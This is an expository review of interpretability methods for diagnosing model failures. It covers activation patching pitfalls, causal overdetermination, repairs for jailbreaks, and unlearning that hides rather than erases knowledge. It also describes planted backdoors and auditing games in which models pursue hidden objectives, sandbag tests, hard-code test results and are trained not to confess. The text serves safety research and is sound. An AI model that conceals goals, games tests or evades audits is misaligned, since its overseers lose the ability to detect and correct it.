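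Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the false version. The midpoint is 2 and Δ is −2, so setting the neuron to zero gives *λ* = 2(2 − 0) / (−2) = −2. Setting it to 2 would remove the neuron's signal. Zero is below the value for the false statement, so an investigator who sets the neuron to zero to remove its signal would instead push the model further towards "false" than the false statement does.

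Patching a single direction can cause a less obvious problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how such a patch can work through a pathway that neither prompt uses. The patch changes only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction *v*:

patched activation = *b* + (*a* · *v* − *b* · *v*)*v*

where *a* is the activation from the source prompt and *b* is the activation being changed.

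In a toy example, an activation has two numbers. The first differs between two prompts, but later layers ignore it. The second could change the answer, but it is 0 on both prompts. If the activations are *a* = (1, 0) and *b* = (−1, 0), patching *a*'s component along the diagonal direction *v* = (1, 1)/√2 into *b* gives (0, 1). The second number is now 1, so the answer changes. An investigator would probably conclude that the direction carries the relevant information, but the model wasn't using that direction for this task.

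The risk is greatest when software searches for the direction that changes the answer most, because the search can find this mixture. Makelov and colleagues found a direction in one of GPT-2's MLP layers that seemed to encode the positions of the names in the John and Mary task, even though the layer contributes very little to the behaviour.

One check is to patch the whole activation. In the example, this gives (1, 0), which leaves the second number at 0 and doesn't change the answer. Another is to remove the part of *v* that doesn't affect later layers and patch with the rest, which doesn't change the answer here either. If the model uses a direction, this second patch should change the answer.

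In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues objected to calling these results illusions, because the pathways do exist in the network. That may be all that matters for controlling a model, but it isn't enough to explain a past failure, because a pathway that was inactive at the time can't have caused it.

### Two causes that are each enough

Suppose an agent's harness includes an instruction to return exactly five papers by a chemist, and preference training has given the model a strong tendency to complete lists. Either might be enough to make the agent invent a fifth paper. In that case, the false title still appears if an engineer only removes the instruction or only weakens the tendency. Under Lewis's original test, a cause is something without which the effect would not have occurred, so neither counts as a cause.

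This is overdetermination, as in the small OR gate example. It differs slightly from a true backup, which does little until the main component fails, but a simple ablation gives the same misleading result in both cases.

The remedy is to test one suspected cause with the other removed. McGrath and colleagues suggest drawing on Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causation, in which something can count as a cause if the effect depends on it when certain other conditions are held fixed. The investigator has to justify the choice of conditions, because the effect can depend on almost anything if the conditions are contrived enough.

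It can also help to measure how often a failure happens, not just whether it happens. As Mueller and colleagues note, Lewis extended the theory in 2000 to causes that affect how or when something happens. Suppose removing the instruction lowers the probability of a false title from 99% to 90%. The odds of a false title fall elevenfold, but the agent still usually fails, so someone who tests a few runs may see no change.

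Testing every combination of heads is impractical, which is another reason to use Gong and colleagues' method. It fixes one set of suspected heads, then tests each remaining head only with and without that set.

### Several explanations that fit equally well

Several explanations may still fit the evidence after more experiments, a problem known as non-identifiability. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logic tasks so that they could list every candidate explanation. In every case, they found more than one that met the field's usual criteria. Different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the network's internal behaviour under intervention, and the same algorithm could match different parts of the network.

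A network can compute even a simple rule in more than one way. For example, it could compute "exactly one of A and B is true" as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". Both methods give the same outputs for all four possible inputs, so behaviour can't show which one the network uses. Méloux and colleagues found that even intervening on the network's internals often left several candidate explanations. Larger networks have many more possible circuits, but their more varied tasks also give investigators more ways to rule explanations out.

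*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that requiring a circuit to be both accurate and as small as possible can still leave many incompatible circuits. For probes and sparse autoencoders, where many models can fit the same data, it recommends restricting which explanations count. For ablation and patching, where several mechanisms may each be enough to produce the behaviour, it recommends more targeted interventions.

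Joshi and colleagues face the same problem in *Causality is Key* when they ask what an edited activation represents. They turn to causal representation learning, the study of which underlying variables researchers can recover from data and under what assumptions.

The most useful step is often to find a case where the remaining explanations predict different results. Suppose a signal that leads a model to invent papers could represent either an author's fame or the number of that author's papers in the training data. Both will be high for most famous chemists. A film star who wrote one scientific paper is a better test, because the signal should be strong if it represents fame and weak if it represents the number of papers.

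### The dead salmon

Testing many components without correcting for the number of tests can produce false attributions. If an investigator tests 1,000 attention heads at the usual 5% threshold and none is related to the failure, about 50 should still appear significant by chance. The same problem appeared in a 2009 study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis tested a large number of tiny brain regions without this correction and found activity that appeared to track the task.

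*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration on a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing. The model's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews still correlated with whether each review was positive, and a probe could use them to predict this better than chance. Other researchers have reported readable sparse autoencoder features in random networks, and one group showed that some causal methods can also find explanations in such networks.

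Correcting for the number of tests removes the chance correlations, but a probe can still accurately predict sentiment from the activations of a network with random weights. Such a network scrambles its input without erasing it, so its activations still depend on whether a review contains "wonderful" or "awful", and the probe can learn to use those differences. The probe's accuracy is therefore not evidence that the network computes sentiment.

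The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should first specify which questions the explanation must answer, which kinds of explanation they will accept, and how they will measure error. The error of an explanation *e* is then

*L*(*e*) = average of *D*(the network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*)

over the chosen questions *q*, where *D* measures how far apart two answers are. A question might be how the output would change if a particular head were removed. Researchers should report this error with its uncertainty, and if several explanations do equally well, they should report all of them.

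Researchers should also test the result against alternatives, such as the same network with random weights, a partly trained version, or data with shuffled labels. This need not take much computing. Suppose a probe for familiar names works better on a trained model than on any of 20 randomised copies. If training made no difference, the trained model would have a 1 in 21 chance of coming first, or about 4.8%.

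The paper acknowledges that a random network is an easy baseline to beat. Beating it suggests that training produced the signal, but not that the signal causes a failure. Random weights are also a poor comparison for many patching experiments, because a random network can't write references at all, whether real or invented. A better comparison is to patch the same number of randomly chosen components in the trained model.

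### Finding a fact and changing it

That kind of comparison has weakened the natural argument that a behaviour must be located in a component if changing that component changes the behaviour. The doubts began with work by Kevin Meng's team on how models recall facts. The team used its tracing results to choose where to edit in ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by making a small change to one MLP layer. ROME worked well, which seemed to support the tracing.

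*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared the strength of the tracing result at a layer with the success of an edit there, for each of 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

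Part of the reason is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for the tracing results to predict. But this can't be the whole explanation. When Hase and colleagues tried other methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation in scores on average, and adding the tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more.

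They suggest that tracing shows which activations carry a fact during normal use, while an edit can override that information from an earlier or later layer. Makelov and colleagues offer a more specific mechanism, showing that a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to patching one direction. Like such a patch, it can work by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer stores the fact.

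Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with truthfulness. They used probes to select 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads. Standard steering of these heads made the model more truthful, while steering random heads had a much smaller effect, which looked like strong evidence that the selected heads mattered. But when they used training to find the best possible edit for each set, the random heads often worked just as well, and both sets came close to fine-tuning the whole model. They also tried 24 heads one at a time and found five that were each enough on their own, none of which had stood out in the probe results.

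The original comparison with random heads was not enough, because the standard steering directions were poor for heads with weak probe signals. An edit that works only at the suspected location is better evidence, but only if the investigator has also looked for the best edit at other locations.

Later studies of facts give mixed results on tracing. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16 for one wording of the prompt, layer 12 for another and layer 20 for a third. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. Tracing closely matched the best layers to edit in one of these models, LLaDA (a rank correlation of .98), but the correlation was only .33 in another, Dream, because edits to Dream worked across a much wider range of layers.

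Location may matter more for removing information than for changing an answer. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposes targeting the layers that look a fact up instead of those that later extract the answer, since knowledge left in the residual stream could still be extracted another way. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) tested the importance of location directly by training personal details of fictional people into known sets of weights. Existing unlearning methods stopped models from giving the details but mostly changed the wrong weights, and the details could be recovered. A simple method removed the information much more reliably when the researchers applied it to the correct weights. They had scattered the details across randomly chosen weights, so the experiment doesn't show how easy it is to find information that a model stored in the ordinary way.

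### Potts's reply to the sceptics

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025) responds claim by claim to critics who take problems like these as a reason to give up on interpretability. He answers the claim that neural networks are too complex to understand by arguing that they are deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to study than living things, which biologists have not given up on.

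The microprocessor experiment weakens this reply. The chip was also deterministic, designed by people and open to any intervention, yet the standard methods gave a misleading account of it. Full access allows better experiments, but researchers still have to choose the right ones.

Other critics say that interpretability hasn't improved AI systems. Potts offers several counterexamples. One is the discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue repeated patterns. That discovery led to better designs for another type of language model. Some of the other examples count only if interpretability is defined broadly enough to include informal analysis of how networks learn, so a critic could accept them and still doubt the value of tracing circuits.

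Potts concedes the most on safety, and would for now rely mainly on behavioural tests to judge a model's risks, while investing in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour. Developers found the causes through informal analysis and fixed them by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as is publicly known, no one traced the flattery to a circuit or to particular activations.

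Anthropic's later investigation into Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested comes closer to the success Potts was looking for than its later investigation into Mythos 5 does.

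## Testing a diagnosis by repair and by planted faults

Investigators can test a diagnosis by repairing the suspected part and checking whether the failure disappears on new cases while the model's other behaviour stays the same. They can also test their methods by having someone plant a fault in a model, then trying to find it without being told what it is.

### What a repair fixes and what it breaks

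Suppose a model that invents papers receives 1,000 new requests, none of which the investigator used in the diagnosis. It invents a paper in 100 cases and responds correctly in the other 900, by naming a real paper or by declining. The investigator blames a signal for familiar names and tries three changes, with these made-up results:

| Change | Inventions fixed (of 100) | Correct responses broken (of 900) | Correct afterwards (of 1,000) |
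|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the familiarity signal | 80 | 9 | 971 |
| Push the model towards refusing | 85 | 270 | 715 |
| Change random components by a similar amount | 12 | 10 | 902 |

The push towards refusing stops the most inventions, but it also breaks 270 correct responses because the model now declines many requests for papers that exist. The random change, which serves as a baseline, fixes 12 inventions and breaks 10 correct responses. The total number of correct responses rises only from 900 to 902 even though 22 responses changed, so fixed and broken cases need separate counts.

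### Repairs that suppress too much

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of damage in repairs for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to help with something it should refuse. They started with 27,870 prompts from 37 public datasets and ran the usable ones on eight open models. After automated filtering and a manual review, they kept the 50 clearest failures for each model, 400 in all. They used each model's own failures because a prompt that the model already refuses leaves nothing to repair.

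They then used another language model to write 29 neighbours for each source prompt. Nineteen are harmful variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings. The other ten are harmless, with five that share the source prompt's structure and five that reuse its alarming words. A precise repair should make the model refuse the source prompt and its 19 harmful variants but still answer the ten harmless neighbours.

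Canesse and colleagues tested four steering methods, which they call activation patching, on four of the models. AST pushes every prompt towards refusal, and CAST does so only when the activations match a certain pattern. AdaSteer varies the push according to how harmful the prompt seems, and AlphaSteer learns how strongly to push, under constraints meant to protect ordinary behaviour. The table gives the results for a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

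| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours not refused | Change in MMLU score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 18.2% | 98.8% | – |
| AlphaSteer | 65.8% | 94.8% | −10.2 |
| AdaSteer | 87.6% | 86.7% | −4.0 |
| AST | 87.1% | 28.4% | −17.2 |
| CAST | 58.5% | 76.8% | −0.5 |

AdaSteer and AST look equally good on the harmful prompts, but AST made the model refuse more than 70% of the harmless neighbours.

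A general test such as MMLU doesn't reliably reveal this damage. CAST lowered the Gemma model's score by half a point on MMLU but by 22 points on the harmless neighbours. In a Llama model, the losses were 0.07 and 26.3 points. With AlphaSteer, Gemma still answered most of the neighbours but lost 10 points on MMLU. The neighbour score is also limited because it counts any reply that isn't a refusal, even a useless one.

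The kinds of harmless prompts that a repair blocks suggest what it responds to. In the Llama model, AlphaSteer rarely blocked harmless prompts that shared alarming words with harmful ones, but often blocked those that shared their structure. It was apparently reacting to the form of the request, although it was meant to target harmful intent.

In the row without steering, the Gemma model refused 18.2% of the harmful set, although it had answered every one of its source prompts. A Qwen model refused 40.1%. Rewording a prompt is sometimes enough to stop the failure, so a repair's success on reworded prompts should be compared with the refusal rate without steering rather than with zero.

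All four methods work by strengthening refusal, and none depends on knowing why the model answered a particular harmful request. Even a perfect score would therefore not establish what caused the original failure.

### Repairs that go around the cause

A repair can also be precise even if the diagnosis is wrong. Suppose the invented papers come from a trained preference for complete lists, but an engineer blames an attention head near the output and retrains it. The head might learn to recognise doubtful titles and replace them with "I don't know". This could fix 80 inventions and break only 9 correct responses, as in the first row of the made-up results, without weakening the preference for complete lists. The model might then start inventing court cases, which the head never learned to recognise.

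One real example is "unlearning", further training that developers use to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. They usually check the result with a test. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had gone through unlearning for cybersecurity and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活*, a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that some of the models scored close to the 25% that guessing among four letters would produce on 1,987 multiple-choice questions. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the answers. The article reports that 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

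Some methods, including those that looked most successful on the ordinary test, had installed something like a switch that disrupted the model's internal computation when the text was about cybersecurity. With four other methods, the right answer seemed to form partway through the network and then be outweighed near the output, where training had made certain always-active neurons 3 to 50 times as active, or hundreds of times in one case.

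The causal evidence comes from undoing these changes. In several models, restoring a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state put some of the suppressed answers back in first place. For two other methods, removing a single direction along which unlearning had shifted the activations raised the share of questions with the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Since such small changes recovered this knowledge, unlearning can't have erased it.

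Evidence gathered without examining the network's internals supports the same conclusion. According to 凤凰网, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained unlearned models in 2024 on some of the facts the models were supposed to have lost. Accuracy on other facts, which the models could not have inferred from the retraining, recovered to 88% of its original level.

A block of this kind may be enough for an operator if users can't alter the model, but it is a poor repair for a model with public weights. It also means that, when testing a diagnosis, a low test score doesn't confirm that the training reached the place where the knowledge is stored.

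Removing a fact can create a different failure. When the researchers disabled the neurons that helped a model identify the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it answered "Jorge Luis Borges", another famous Latin American writer, instead of "I don't know". They suspect that some ordinary hallucinations arise in the same way, when a model lacks a fact and gives a plausible answer instead. An engineer who checked only that the model no longer answered "García Márquez" would have missed the new error.

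A successful repair is stronger evidence for a diagnosis when the diagnosis predicts more than that the failure will stop. For example, the harm-pressure repair in Claude 3.5 Haiku still worked when the researchers confined it to the attention queries they had blamed. Similarly, if a preference for complete lists causes the invented papers, weakening that preference should also reduce padding in lists of historical events or chemical compounds, whereas adding a filter for doubtful titles should not. An investigator can also put the suspected fault into a model that doesn't have it and see whether the same failure appears.

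Detecting a fault doesn't guarantee a way to repair it. Harabor, Ye and colleagues (*Ghost Hunt*, November 2026) tried to switch off planted backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger, in 16 models. Steering along the direction of a probe based on earlier work on backdoor detection worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but someone who downloads a suspicious model wouldn't know the trigger. They also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

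### Networks with a known circuit

Planted faults differ in how much researchers know about them. Researchers who train a model to misbehave know the behaviour and the training data, but usually not which components produce the behaviour. To check a claim about components, they need a network whose mechanism they already know.

One of the five models in *MIB*, a benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), meets this requirement. Its makers trained it to complete the sentences about John and Mary using a circuit they had specified, so they can check directly whether a method ranks the true connections above the others. The other four are ordinary models whose true circuits nobody knows. MIB tests them on two tracks.

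In circuit localisation, a method ranks a network's components or connections by their importance to a task. The researchers keep only the top-ranked ones, disable the rest and calculate the circuit's faithfulness:

*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)) / (*m*(full) − *m*(empty))

Here *m* is a logit difference, and the empty circuit has every component disabled. If *m* is 4.0 for the full model, −1.0 for the empty circuit and 3.0 for the circuit being tested, *f* is 4.0 / 5.0 = 0.8. The researchers repeat this for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it, so that the results don't depend on a single cut-off that happens to favor one method.

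They summarise the results with two scores. The performance score averages *f* over the sizes, which favours components that help the model do the task. The distance score averages how far *f* is from 1, which favours circuits that behave like the full model, including its harmful parts. The distance score is better for studying failures, because a component that pushes towards the wrong answer is often what an investigator is looking for.

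Causal variable localisation starts from a proposed algorithm. For a multiple-choice question, the algorithm might first find the position of the right option and then look up its letter. The method must then locate where the network stores an intermediate value, such as the position. If the location is right, replacing the value there with the one from another prompt should change the answer as the algorithm predicts.

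Attribution methods and methods that optimise which components to include did best at locating circuits. Distributed alignment search, which uses training to find a direction that behaves like the proposed variable, did best at locating causal variables. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the ordinary dimensions of the activations, though this result predates the 2026 dispute over neurons and features.

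These results help an investigator choose a method, but they don't prove that its findings are correct. In the ordinary models, a circuit scores well if it reproduces the behaviour, and several different circuits may do that. A direction found by training could also work through a dormant pathway of the kind Makelov and colleagues described. And because the benchmark uses tasks that models mostly get right, it measures how well methods explain success, and an investigator can only infer how well they explain errors.

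### Auditing games

In an auditing game, the investigators don't know what the model's fault is. Anthropic's researchers ran one in 2025 with a model they had trained to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in reward models. Three of four human teams discovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another 2025 game, teams looked for models that deliberately underperformed on tests, but couldn't identify them from their outputs alone.

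Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced them with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, and built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours among them. These behaviours include flattery, inventing references on AI safety, and secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers taught each behaviour either with example conversations or with documents describing it, then trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run and succeeded if any was right.

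With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful additions didn't look inside the model at all. They used a helper model to write many varied prompts, and the best of them raised success to 58.0%. The effect of internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Average change from adding an internal tool (points) |
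|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitating evasive answers | +6.7 (from 40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Conversations | Imitating evasive answers | +0.9 (from 33.5% to 34.4%) |
| Documents | Also penalised for confessing | −3.5 |
| Conversations | Also penalised for confessing | −3.8 |

An internal tool can make an audit worse by sending the agent after false leads. When the researchers steered models towards honesty, the models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. The agent also failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

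One success involved a model that was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations. In general, though, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that activation oracles have not given auditing agents clear gains.

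The neuron study found a much larger benefit. Shone and Dunlap gave Claude Opus 5.5 a set of 68 fine-tuned models, 58 with hidden behaviours and 10 without. Three versions of the auditor examined each of the 58 models three times, with the following results as 凤凰网 reports them:

| What the auditor could use | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, plus steering along the direction that fine-tuning changed most | 61% |
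| Outputs and steering, plus readings from neurons | 75% |

The neurons added 14 points, and steering accounted for the rest of the improvement. The neurons were especially useful when the behaviour never appeared in the outputs. One model had learned to bring up Israeli food only in 2027. None of the auditing prompts mentioned that year, but the auditor with neuron readings still identified the behaviour all three times.

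The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The neuron study compared each fine-tuned model with its original, which shows what fine-tuning changed but can't reveal a fault the original already had. It also used a much stronger auditor. The output-only auditor may also have been at a disadvantage, because it seems to have used prompts chosen in advance, while the best tools in *AuditBench* generated new ones. A fair test would give both kinds of help to the same auditor. The percentages also exclude the ten clean models, so an auditor wouldn't lose points for reporting hidden behaviour in every model.

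Success in these games mostly means finding out what a model does. An investigator of a recurring failure usually knows that already and wants to know why the model does it. An auditor could correctly report that a model invents references on AI safety without identifying any of the internal components involved.

### How planted faults differ from unplanned ones

Most planted faults come from narrow fine-tuning, which can leave readable traces even when the model processes unrelated text. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (a "model organism" is a model with a planted behaviour), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters. They gave models with about a billion parameters one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military conversations. They trained each quirk with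 seven methods, adjusted so that the resulting models showed it about equally often.

Some versions were still far easier to diagnose than others, though no method of planting the quirk consistently produced the easiest version across quirks, tools and types of model. The hardest versions often included those in which the researchers had built the quirk into the model's original preference training instead of adding it afterwards. Training a new model on the responses of one with the quirk usually made the quirk even harder to find. This adds to the evidence that narrowly planted faults make diagnostic tools look better than they are.

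Planting a fault can also make tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting faults often damages the rest of the model. In one public collection, the models' chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's. Their written reasoning scored 46.7% on a scale where 100% means a classifier can't tell it from the original's. One model had learned to answer only "yes" or "no" and gave no reason when an auditor asked for one. An audit by conversation was therefore bound to fail, although an undamaged model might have explained itself.

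Among 19 models with the cake, food and submarine quirks, the logit lens revealed the quirk more clearly in those that had kept more general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. The training method could have affected both, so this doesn't establish that the lost knowledge hid the quirk. Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend training on pairs of better and worse answers, then moving the weights part of the way back towards the original:

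new weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × fine-tuned weights

Setting *q* to 1 keeps the full fault and all the damage, and setting it to 0 restores the original model. The researcher looks for a value in between that preserves the behaviour without the damage.

Better training can't remove every difference between planted faults and natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which measures interpretability tools by how much they improve an AI agent's predictions, notes that it is unclear whether benefits measured on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. A planted fault also has an answer that somebody wrote down beforehand, and usually only one cause. Anthropic found no single root cause in training for Mythos 5's behaviour, and a game with one right answer can't measure whether investigators would recognise such a case. Researchers could make the games harder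 by planting two separate causes of the same failure and giving full credit only to investigators who find both.
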